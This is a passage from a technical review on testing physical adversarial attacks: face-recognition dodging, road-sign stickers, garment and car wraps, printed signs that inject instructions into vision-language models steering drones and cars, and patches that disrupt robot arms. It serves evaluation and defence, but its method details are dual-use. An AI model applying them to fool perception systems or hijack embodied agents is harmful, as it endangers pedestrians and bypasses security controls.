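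Pose also mattered, and its effect depended on the type of network. For one type, each degree that the attacker turned or tilted their head away from the camera multiplied the odds of success by about 0.94, which roughly halves them at ten degrees. For the other, tilting the head up or down by ten degrees tripled the odds. An attacker who knows which type the system uses can therefore choose a pose that improves their odds.

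The impersonation rates in the 2018 experiment also depend on being able to switch targets, which an intruder may not be able to do. When an impersonation failed, the researchers drew another target at random, and they went through 22 targets to obtain 12 results. This procedure fits an attacker who only needs to be taken for some employee, but one who needs a particular person's access would do worse.

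### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Leonenkova and Shumitskaya tested their phone-screen attack on a commercial camera whose software the attacker cannot inspect. Five volunteers each tried five patches five times, for 125 trials per method. The two versions of the new method stopped the camera from identifying the volunteer correctly in 56% and 48% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier methods. A blank screen or a random pattern did not have this effect, so it did not come merely from the phone covering part of the face. However, the test measured dodging, which can help someone avoid a watchlist match but wouldn't get them through a door that opens only for recognised faces.

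In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues filmed ten people walking towards a camera with a printed patch on their foreheads. They designed the patch using only the similarity scores of one network, ArcFace, and also tested it on another, FaceNet. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63–67% of frames indoors and 66–72% outdoors. FaceNet did so in 92–99% of frames.

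Those percentages are per frame, and ArcFace still identified the wearer in roughly a third of the frames. A system that needs only one match in a minute of video would probably have recognised the wearer. Dodging has to work in every frame the system checks, while impersonation may need to work in only one.

The FaceNet figures also need a comparison with a dummy patch. In a digital test, Kaznacheev and colleagues pasted an unoptimised strip of another person's forehead onto the face. This fooled FaceNet 68% of the time, against 86% for the optimised patch. For ArcFace the figures were 6% and 81%. Much of the effect on FaceNet may therefore come from covering the forehead. They report no such comparison for the filmed test.

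*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) studies impersonation at a kiosk or an indoor entrance. The attacker stands behind a transparent reflector that lays an image of the target's face over the attacker's own, and can adjust the image's strength on the spot. The paper reports that the attack achieved high impersonation rates against five open-source face matchers and also evaded the software meant to detect fakes.

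But they used photographs of 100 people on a laptop screen in place of live attackers. They argue that live subjects would not change their conclusions, partly because the presentation attack detectors (software that checks for a live person) rejected fewer than 7% of the untouched faces. Those faces were also on a screen, so the detectors should have rejected them. Tests on detectors that accept a face on a screen can't show whether the reflection would work with a live person. The evidence against the matchers is better, because a matcher only compares faces.

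*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, reports physical tests in which three-dimensional adversarial shapes evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. These tests show that commercial products are vulnerable, but the number of systems evaded does not measure how often the attacks succeed.

### Fixing the light and pose helps both sides

An operator can block the daylight, install a steady lamp and mark where people should stand. Genuine photographs of the same person then look more alike, so the operator can demand a closer match without turning away staff. But the attacker also has only one set of conditions to prepare for, and can reproduce it to rehearse.

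When only one condition is possible, the everywhere, fixed, responsive and staged values all equal the success rate of the best pattern in that condition. Restricting a test to one condition can raise the success rate of an attacker who couldn't choose the condition, but never that of one who could. In the earlier example of patches A and B, allowing only the close view would raise the success rate of an attacker who has to leave one patch in place from 0.50 to 0.90, the same as for an attacker who can choose the view. Allowing only the far view would limit both to 0.40.

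A close, well-lit view gives the clearest picture of both a face and any pattern on it, so an operator should measure the attack in each candidate layout before choosing one. Varying the light at random is a weaker defence than it seems, because the attacker who achieved the 88% dodging rate in the 2018 experiment had prepared for changing light.

### Running the test

Each trial should be one session at the camera, from the first presentation until the system accepts the person or locks them out. The tester should allow as many presentations as the system does, and as many sessions as an attacker could manage before someone intervened. If the system doesn't limit presentations, the tester can set a time limit and report the success rate after one presentation, after five and at the end.

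A test should budget the attacker's practice queries separately from attempts at the door, because a lockout there doesn't restrict practice elsewhere. Kaznacheev and colleagues queried ArcFace about 10,000 times to design their patch. In a purely digital test on the commercial service Face++, Sharif and colleagues needed an average of 25 to 134 queries, depending on the pair of faces.

The next table uses the four entries from the threat-model record for a door with face recognition.

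| Condition | Entry | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Pose, expression, distance, moment | Sets | Lets the attacker search for the best combination |
| Pattern and its position on the face | Sets | Allows changes between attempts |
| Installed lighting | Knows | Leaves it as it is, but allows rehearsal under a copy |
| Daylight, if any | Reacts | Lets the attacker choose the hour and adapt the pattern |
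| Sensor noise, automatic exposure | Accepts | Leaves them alone |
| Person to impersonate | Sets or accepts | States which, and doesn't replace difficult targets in the second case |

The search for a pattern and pose should use real captures from the start. Once the attacker has settled on both, the tester needs fresh sessions to measure the success rate, because the best of fifty tries looks good partly by luck. The tester should also capture the same people without a pattern and with a dummy pattern of the same size. The later section on counting successes covers how many sessions are enough.

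An impersonation attack succeeds only if the same session passes every check. If 60% of sessions pass the check for a live person and 60% match the target, the share that passes both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so separate pass rates for the two checks don't determine the attack's success rate.

A high score in this test is weak evidence that an attack will work on a moving camera. The attacker in the test could keep trying until they found one good view, while someone who puts a pattern on a sign, a shirt or a vehicle has to accept whatever views the camera gets. A low score is more informative because the staged score is an upper limit on the same patterns' success rate per frame with the same camera and model. If a thorough search finds no view in which any of the patterns works, they should also fail when a car drives past.

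## Testing against an attacker who controls a surface but not how it is seen

Someone who puts stickers on a road sign has to choose one design and leave it there. Cameras in passing cars then capture it from different distances and angles, and in different light. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any pattern could work across such varied conditions.

### The dispute of 2017

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that the adversarial patterns of the time could not reliably fool a detector as viewing distance and angle changed. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs so that the YOLO detector would miss the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. If a printed sign fills the width of the sheet, those distances correspond to roughly 2 and 5 metres from a full-size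 sign.

The table gives the share of sheets on which YOLO found a stop sign, and the attack gain in percentage points.

| Method | 0.5 m: clean, altered | 1.5 m: clean, altered | Gain at 0.5 m | Gain at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (one step) | 65%, 57% | 28%, 29% | 8 | −1 |
| Iterative | 65%, 29% | 28%, 27% | 36 | 1 |
| L-BFGS (searches for a small change that works) | 65%, 34% | 28%, 33% | 31 | −5 |

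The iterative method's gain was 36 points at half a metre but almost nothing at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attribute this to scale, since a sign further away covers fewer pixels in the camera's image and the fine detail of the pattern merges.

A coarser pattern can instead become more effective with distance. Lu and colleagues also altered 30 signs to fool a sign classifier, which produced broader patches of colour. With the fast method, these signs lowered the recognition rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance and weakens on either side of it.

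They then fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. YOLO rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one drive it labelled a sign as a sports ball for two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car could simply take a majority vote over its recent frames.

That conclusion went further than the evidence. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs, so no attack could have raised the miss rate there by more than 28 percentage points. More importantly, all three methods designed each pattern for a single view. The fixed value depends on the *best* pattern for an attacker who can't choose the viewing conditions, and testing single-view patterns gives only a lower limit on it.

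Lu and colleagues saw this gap and asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that works in most viewing conditions. By December, three of the four had changed their answer in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which presented a method that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN and also worked on physical objects, although it needed large changes to the image.

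### Averaging over many views

The general method came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who cited the failure that Lu and colleagues had found as the problem to solve. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for the surface $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

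- $x$ is the original surface and $x'$ the altered one.
- $T$ describes the viewing conditions that the attacker expects and how often each occurs. One condition drawn from it is $t$, and $t(x')$ is the picture that a camera would take of the altered surface in that condition.
- $P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label when it receives that picture.
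- $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over all those conditions.
- $d$ measures how different the two surfaces look, using a colour scale that roughly matches human perception. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much visible change the attacker will tolerate.

Because a computer can't average over infinitely many conditions, the program draws a batch of 40, renders the object in each, works out which small change to the surface would raise the average, makes that change and repeats with a partly new batch. This requires the attacker to know the network's parameters and to have a renderer that can trace each pixel back to a point on the surface.

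An invented example with two equally likely views shows what is lost in the averaging. The first two columns of numbers are the probabilities that the network assigns to the attacker's label.

| Pattern | Close | Far | Plain average | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the close view | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −1.52 |
| Uneven compromise | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| Even compromise | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.43 |

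If all three patterns are equally visible, EOT selects the even compromise because its average logarithm is the highest. Compared with the first pattern, that pattern gives up 0.25 in the close view to gain 0.55 in the far one. An attacker who can stage the capture would pick the first pattern and bring the camera close.

The uneven compromise has a slightly better plain average, but EOT does not select it because the logarithm heavily penalises very low probabilities. This shifts EOT slightly from the fixed value towards the everywhere value, which depends on a pattern's worst view.

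An attacker can also make a pattern more visible so that it works under more viewing conditions. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the surface. For example, a pattern that only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees can be fainter than one that must also survive shifts and changes of size.

### The turtle and the baseball

In simulation, Athalye and colleagues designed 200 surfaces for ten 3D models. On average, the network gave the label the attacker chose in 83.4% of random views. The standard deviation was 21.7 points because some surfaces fooled the network much less often than the rest.

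They then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each one 100 times from many sides. The network, Inception v3, had recognised the unaltered prints every time.

| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 ("rifle") | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 ("espresso") | 31 | 10 |

Many of the other wrong labels were close to the chosen one, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. An attacker who only wanted the turtle to go unrecognised would count 98 successes instead of 82.

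This was strong evidence that one surface can work from nearly any angle, but weaker evidence on distance, which had been the main objection. While designing the printed objects, the program rotated them in every direction and varied the brightness from half to double, but it varied the camera's distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. A stop sign's image in a car's camera grows nearly fourfold as the car approaches from 15 to 4 metres. Also, Inception v3 is a classifier, so it didn't have to find the object before labelling it.

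EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside the set that the attacker sampled. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that their printed objects still worked in quite different lighting despite their crude camera model. A pattern may therefore work outside the sampled conditions, but only measurement can establish whether it does.

### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time and used real photographs as well as synthetic changes. Their search looks for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

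$$\lambda \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

$M_x$ is the mask, a grid of ones where a sticker may go and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the pattern by it removes any part that would fall on the background or the rest of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, and $NPS$ is the penalty given earlier for unprintable colours.

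The last term averages $J$ over photographs $x_i$ of the sign, taken from various distances and angles. $J$ measures how far the answer of the network $f_\theta$ is from the attacker's label $y^*$. For each photograph, $T_i$ tilts and scales the pattern to match the sign. Real photographs include optical effects that a renderer might leave out, but someone has to take them, and each one covers only one view.

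Later methods often add a smoothness term. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* uses the usual one, total variation:

$$TV = \sum_{\text{all pixels}} \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

Here $a$ is the difference in colour between a pixel and the next one across, and $b$ is the difference between that pixel and the next one down. A black and white chequerboard with squares one pixel wide scores about seven times as much as one with squares ten pixels wide. From a distance the fine board blurs to grey while the coarse one stays visible, so the penalty makes the search favour patterns that can still be seen on a small sign.

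Eykholt and colleagues tested their signs from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and then from a moving car. They attacked two classifiers that they had trained themselves, one on American and one on German road signs. They counted an attack as successful when the classifier output the speed limit the attacker had chosen.

| Pattern | Classifier | Fixed positions | Frames from the car |
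|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers that spell words, like graffiti | American | 10 of 15 | Not tested |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

All five failures of the word stickers occurred within 10 feet of the sign, four of them at an angle. Five of the 15 test positions are at 5 feet, with angles up to 60 degrees, while all those at 25 feet and beyond are head-on. A success rate over "15 distances and angles" therefore includes no view that is both distant and at an angle.

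In the driving test, the camera started recording about 250 feet from the sign, on a straight track at up to 20 mph, and the classifier received every tenth frame. It labelled the clean sign correctly in all of them. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it, much as it had when they designed the attack, but a real car cannot rely on hand cropping. With looser automatic crops, the abstract stickers produced the attacker's label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They caused some error in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

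The test used a couple of recordings for each pattern. They contain enough frames to show that the stickers worked over a range of distances, but they are only a couple of trials if each approach to the sign counts as one. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since small classifiers fed with cropped signs differ greatly from current driving systems. A later section covers tests on commercial cars.

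### Patterns that imitate wear

Someone may report a sign with odd stickers but probably won't report one that is scratched and faded. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator on photographs of clean and damaged signs, then searches the realistic damage it can produce for a kind that makes the classifier err. The attacker sees the classifier's confidence scores but not its parameters, and the attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label.

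On stored images, the attack's average success rate across eight classifiers was 91.4% on one set of signs and 93.3% on another. Those averages overstate the attack's effect because some of the classifiers already misread many unaltered signs. One had an error rate of 91% under attack and 17% on unaltered signs, so the attack added 73 points. When the attacker designed the damage on one classifier and tried it on the others, average success was between 45% and 64% on the first set and between 28% and 41% on the second.

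Irshad and colleagues also asked 32 people to rate how realistic the signs looked from 1 to 5. Real signs averaged 4.17, signs with imitation damage 3.66 and signs attacked with shadows 1.66. This supports the claim that the damage looks natural in a picture, though a driver or a road inspector sees the sign at full size.

For the physical test, they printed clean and altered versions of a 50 speed-limit sign and photographed both indoors and outdoors. The sign type, printer and camera stayed the same, while distance, angle and light varied. They show sample photographs that the classifier gets wrong but give no success rate. The search stops as soon as one stored image fools the classifier and, unlike EOT, does not average over views. The high digital scores are therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a moving camera.

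No one damaged a real sign either. A flat print of rust reflects light differently from real rust, and an attacker would have to reproduce the chosen scratches on metal.

### Patches for more than one detector

An attacker often doesn't know which detector a car uses. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore designed one patch against two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They put it on vehicles and people rather than on signs.

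The measure was mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100% for how completely and accurately a detector finds objects of every class. SSD, a detector not used to design the patch, scored 32% on images with the patch, 57% with a plain grey patch of the same size, and 52% with a white one. The pattern itself therefore lowered the score by 20 to 25 points, depending on which plain patch it is compared with, and the rest of the drop came from covering part of the object.

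Designing for several detectors involves the same compromise as designing for several views. A patch designed on YOLOv5 and SSD brought SSD down to 21.0% and the average over all three detectors to 29.3%. A patch designed on all three brought the average down further, to 27.7%, but left SSD at 30.7%, nearly ten points higher than the first patch did.

In these tests the program pasted the patch onto the centre of every object and scaled it to fit. A patch on the back of a truck appears at the truck's centre only when the camera is directly behind it. Zhu and colleagues also rendered patches on trucks in a driving simulator and photographed printed ones on vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors, with varying viewpoints, light and backgrounds. They describe the physical success rates as high but give only example pictures and no figures, so the evidence for transfer between detectors is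 digital.

### Curved bodies and folding cloth

A flat sign changes shape in a simple way when the camera moves because the whole surface tilts together, whereas parts of clothing and car bodies tilt by different amounts. On a cylinder of radius $r$, a strip at distance $s$ around the surface from the point facing the camera looks $\cos(s/r)$ times as wide as it would at that point.

When a wearer faces the camera, a pattern 30 cm wide on a torso with a radius of 15 cm appears at full width in the centre but shrinks to about 54% at its edges, which are 57 degrees round the body. If the wearer turns by 40 degrees, one edge ends up 97 degrees from the direction of the camera and disappears. A flat patch turned by the same 40 degrees would shrink evenly to 77% and stay fully visible. EOT that samples only flat rotations therefore doesn't optimise the pattern for uneven shrinking or hidden edges.

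Folds are harder still because they hide strips of the pattern, bring separate parts together, and change with every step. In 2020 Xu and others designed a T-shirt pattern using a mathematical model of how a sheet bends. The printed shirt hid its wearer from the YOLOv2 detector in 57% of video frames, compared with 18% for the best earlier method. The detector still found the wearer in the other 43%, which is often enough for many systems to register a person.

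An attacker can also tile a small pattern all over a garment. According to Fast Company Middle East, the tiles survive the cutting of the cloth, and some of the pattern stays visible whichever part of the garment the camera sees. This helps when the garment folds or the wearer turns, but not with changes in distance, because the size of the tiles is critical.

The most systematic recent test, in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), displayed each patch in turn on a screen instead of using cloth. Six life-sized cardboard figures stood behind the screen. The researchers fixed the pose, the light and the position of the patch. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres, the horizontal angle up to 45 degrees either way and the vertical angle up to 20 degrees. They also ran every test with a blank screen and with random noise.

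The researchers reported how confident the detector was that it had found a person, rather than how often the patches succeeded. Their patches, made of cells of uniform colour to work at different scales, usually lowered that confidence more than an older patch did. The effect tended to shrink with distance, but the researchers called it erratic, with large jumps at some distances. The patches failed in most cases with real people who turned and moved about. The researchers also tried other detectors in the physical test but found the results too weak to report.

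A pattern on a shirt would probably do worse than the same pattern on a screen, which needs no printer and supplies its own light, or on cardboard, which doesn't fold.

### The wrapped Toyota

In August 2026 several outlets reported a test with a whole vehicle. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher who runs the noRecognition project, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and driven it past a Flock camera. Flock's roadside cameras read number plates and identify vehicles. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell* reports that the camera recorded the car, but the software did not classify it as a car. Bitdefender adds that the software logged nothing and that the wheels had caused difficulty.

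The result rests on Swearingen's own account. TechSpot reports that he told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." Donut Media, which worked with him on the car, planned to publish a video but had not released it when Carscoops wrote about the test.

The car, the wrap and the camera were fixed. Carscoops describes a single test and gives no distance, speed or light. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate above 5%. A fair comparison would also need the same car driven past the same camera in the same way, both without a wrap and with a bright, unoptimised one. Without those runs, nobody can tell how much of the result came from the pattern, from an unusual-looking car or from an ordinary miss.

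Swearingen had also run about 31.7 million digital tests beforehand. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tried, but that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several others. The digital tests may have helped him find a promising design, but they do not count as further drives past the camera.

This attacker also has more control than someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign, because the roadside camera is fixed and the driver can choose the lane, speed and time of day to suit it. Success against the roadside camera would be weaker evidence that the wrapped car would also succeed against another car's camera, because the other driver sets much of the distance and angle.

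The claim is still plausible, because researchers have repeatedly hidden objects from detectors in narrower conditions. But the test shows at most that the wrap can work once, which isn't enough to establish a success rate.

### What to test and report

The tester's main job for this class is to vary the conditions the attacker can't control. These steps apply to signs, clothing and vehicles.

- Write down the *design range* before testing: every distance, angle, lighting condition, camera and model that the attacker used to make the pattern.
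- Fix the pattern before the first test capture, and print more than one copy. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied from one 3D print to the next.
- Make the clean control from the same material. In the driving test by Lu and colleagues, YOLO detected even the clean printed signs only from closer than a real sign, which is brighter and more reflective. Comparing an altered print with a real metal sign would have credited the pattern with the effect of the paper.
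- Add a control with an unoptimised pattern of the same size and contrast. For imitation wear, use a sign with natural damage of similar severity.
- Check that the system reliably finds the clean object at each distance. Where it doesn't, report the distance but draw no conclusion about the attack.
- Move the camera along whole approaches, including views that are both distant and oblique. Reconstructed scenes such as those in AdvScene, which a later section covers, can fill in views that a road test misses.
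- Repeat the test with the same pattern in sun, in shade and at night.
- For clothing, use several wearers who walk, turn and sit. For a vehicle, include its sides and corners and any parts the wrap leaves bare.
- Include at least one camera and one model that the attacker did not use, and publish weak results along with strong ones.
- Give the success rate and the attack gain for each band of distance and angle, and state whether a trial is a frame or an approach.

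Tests on surveillance systems should also include the tracker and any thermal cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out that a tracker may recover a person whom the detector misses in some frames, and that many systems add thermal cameras at night. A printed pattern that works only in visible light may not affect a thermal camera. They also warn that success with one camera or at one distance does not support strong claims about real use.

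The most common error in testing against this class of attacker is to report results only at the distances and angles used in the optimisation. Suppose a pattern designed for 4 to 15 metres works in 90% of frames in that range but in only 10% of frames from further away. The car in the earlier example, at 25 mph, records about 54 frames between 45 and 15 metres and about 20 between 15 and 4 metres. The pattern then works in about 23 of the 74 frames, or 32%, rather than 90%, because the attacker cannot keep the car within the design range.

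To avoid this error, the tester should map the operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which the finished pattern works. They can start inside the design range and move outward in small steps, but they shouldn't stop at the first failure, because success doesn't always fall steadily with distance. When Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a microwave oven to make a classifier label it a phone, the sticker worked at every position up to 10 feet, failed at 15 feet and worked again at 20.

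## Testing against an attacker who can only add something to the scene

An attacker who can't touch the robot, the road or the signs can still put up a poster. They choose what it shows and where it stands, but not how large it looks to the camera, what passes in front of it or what lies behind it. The real target stays unaltered in the camera's image, so the poster has to outweigh correct evidence.

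An added object's size tightly limits how much of the picture it can cover. For a camera with a 4:3 picture and a 60-degree horizontal field of view, a flat object of $A$ square metres facing it from $D$ metres away covers about $A/D^2$ of the picture. A poster of one square metre fills 1% of the picture at 10 metres and 4% at 5 metres. To fill 10%, it has to be within about 3.2 metres of the camera.

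### One patch for any picture

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, an early study that is now mainly of historical interest, looked for a single pattern that would work in any scene. Their patch $\hat{p}$ solves

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T,\, l \sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

$A$ rotates and resizes the patch $p$ according to $t$, then pastes it into a picture $x$ at position $l$, and $\hat{y}$ is the attacker's target label. This is EOT that also averages over backgrounds. The formula has no penalty for visible change.

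Brown and colleagues designed patches to make classifiers output the label "toaster". They designed one patch on five classifiers and tested it on the same five, and designed another on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. At each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 pictures. An ordinary photograph of a toaster, pasted in the same way, was far less effective, so the patch did more than add a toaster to the scene. But the patch had to be much larger than a change designed for one known picture, which can work by altering a single pixel in a thousand.

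There is little evidence from physical tests. One classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, and as "toaster" with 99% once the printed patch lay beside the banana. The patch also fooled a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers advise keeping the print within 20 degrees of upright. They write that an attacker does not need to know the lighting or camera angle beforehand, but the trials they counted varied only the patch's position, size and rotation in stored pictures.

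Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a picture containing several things, and so learns to pick the most conspicuous one. They expected a detector to report a toaster at the patch and treat the rest of the picture normally. If they are right, an added object is most dangerous to a system that turns the whole view into one output, such as a classifier or a model that chooses a robot's next action.

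### Signs that a model reads and obeys

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It can read text within a picture, so an attacker can give it instructions by placing writing in the scene. In an early digital test, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues drew instructions onto stored images (*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, 2024). GPT-4V carried out the attacker's task instead of its original one in 15.8% of cases.

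*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to signs placed in front of drones and cars. The attacker can query the model and knows the developer's standing instructions to it, but not its parameters. First, a second language model proposes short phrases and gets feedback on which ones the target followed. Then a search combines these phrases with colours and keeps the combinations that work on the most pictures of the scene. The search optimises for the fixed value because a single sign must work on all the pictures.

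They tested three tasks. A drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, with the sign on the crowded one. A car had to choose its next manoeuvre, often with pedestrians ahead. A drone had to find a particular police car, and the attacker put the sign on a different car. The table gives results on pictures that the search had not used. Without a sign, "success" means the model gave the attacker's answer anyway.

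| Task | Model | No sign | With sign | Attack gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% | 71.4 |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 8B | 21.9% | 52.2% | 30.3 |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 79.8 |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% | 18.2 |
| Police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% | 91.0 |
| Police car | InternVL2.5 8B | 15.0% | 66.5% | 51.5 |

GPT-4o was easier to attack in every task, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its being better at reading text. Both models date from 2024, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to current models.

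The wording mattered more than the colours. On the pictures used in the search, a landing sign with good colours but poor wording worked on GPT-4o 6.3% of the time. Good wording in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time, and good wording in good colours 72.8%. In the other five combinations of task and model, choosing the colours raised the success rate of good wording by only 5 to 18 percentage points.

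Burbano and colleagues also designed a separate landing sign for each picture, as an attacker could if they knew the exact view in advance. This raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 72.8% to 84.4% on those pictures. On new pictures, these signs succeeded 48.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the sign designed to work across many views. A test that redesigns the sign for every view therefore overstates how well a fixed sign can work.

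In the physical test, one small robot car stood in front of another, so the correct answer for the rear car was to stop. The attack added a printed sign telling that car to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the car in front | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The success rate of at least 87% in the paper's introduction is for GPT-4o only. The rates count wrong answers to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The photographs varied in light and position, but Burbano and colleagues pooled the results. Moving the sign off the obstacle barely changed the success rate on GPT-4o and lowered it by 12 percentage points on InternVL, which is less than the spread in the InternVL results. The comparison without an attack had no sign at all, so the effect of a blank sign is unknown.

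In a simulated flight, a sign reading "Safe to land" drew the drone to the wrong roof in 92% of runs. Every run replayed the same flight path, so this is weak evidence about other flight paths.

### What the attacker knows about a robot arm

A vision-language-action model takes a camera picture and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle in the pot", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Researchers mostly test attacks on these models in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of tabletop tasks. They measure the share of tasks the robot completes, so a lower share means a stronger attack.

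The published patches differ in what the attacker gets to see. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) re-ran earlier patches whose makers had full access to the model and to recordings of whole runs, and designed its own patch for models the attacker has never seen. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also designed a patch on one model and moved it to others. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) allowed the attacker only the first few frames of a run.

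| What the attacker has | Patch made on | Robot's model | Tasks completed, clean | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model and whole runs | OpenVLA | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0–10.3% |
| Partial access to the model and the first 30 frames | OpenVLA | OpenVLA | about 76.5% | 19.0% |
| Only a related model | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 5.8% |
| Only an unrelated model | OpenVLA | π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% |
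| Only an unrelated model | FastWAM | π0 | 93.0% | 26.0% |

Wang, Han and colleagues fixed the patch after at most 40 frames, in runs that could last from 220 to 520 steps. The robot failed in 81.0% of runs when the attacker had seen 30 frames and in 58.7% when the attacker had seen 10. These rates include failures that would have happened without the patch. Lu, Yu and colleagues measured a failure rate of about 23.5% for OpenVLA without a patch. If the same rate applied here, the patch raised the failure rate by roughly 58 percentage points with 30 frames and 35 with 10.

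One older method made OpenVLA fail every time when the attacker could use whole runs, but only 59% of the time when the attacker had 30 frames. The 30-frame test also limited the method to 50 rounds of optimisation, so having fewer frames may not explain the whole drop.

Seeing the run itself may matter less than this suggests. The patch in the third row was made from recordings of other runs on a related model, and it still stopped the robot almost every time. An attacker with public recordings of similar robots may not need to watch the robot they are attacking.

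The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Lu, Yu and colleagues' patch barely affected π0, whose design and training differ greatly from OpenVLA's. But when Liu, Lin and colleagues rebuilt the same method on FastWAM and placed the patch under the object the robot had to move, π0 completed only 49% of tasks. The source model and the placement both changed, so we can't tell from these tests which change mattered. Even so, a patch's poor transfer to a model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

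Patch size has a clearer effect. In simulation, Lu, Yu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT against a patch made from recordings of real robots and varied how much of the picture the patch covered.

| Share of picture | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No patch | 97.0% |
| 3% | 79.8% |
| 5% | 61.5% |
| 7% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 20.8% |

By the rule at the start of this section, a patch that covers 3% of the image covers 10% when the camera is 1.8 times closer. The same print can therefore hinder one robot slightly and stop another whose camera is mounted lower.

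The best-documented physical test is by Wang, Han and colleagues, who put an 18 cm printed patch on a stand, roughly facing the camera above a real robot arm. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch reduced the completion rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. They did not repeat the test with an unoptimised print. Liu, Lin and colleagues found in simulation that this comparison can considerably change how such results are interpreted.

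| Robot's model | Clean | Random patch | Optimised patch | Drop due to the pattern (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 29.8 |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 55.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 47.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 37.5 |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 50.3 |

Any conspicuous square under the object disrupted these robots to some degree, and a patch of random colours made FastWAM fail about a third of the tasks it had otherwise completed. Some of the 50 to 60 point drop in the physical test may also be due to the mere presence of a conspicuous square.

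### Where the patch lies

Liu, Lin and colleagues also moved their optimised patch to three fixed spots on the table. The five models then completed between 50% and 91% of tasks, compared with 26% to 50% when the patch lay under the object. On FastWAM, even a random patch under the object did more damage than the optimised patch at any of the fixed spots. A tester who optimises the pattern but places it badly can therefore miss most of the risk.

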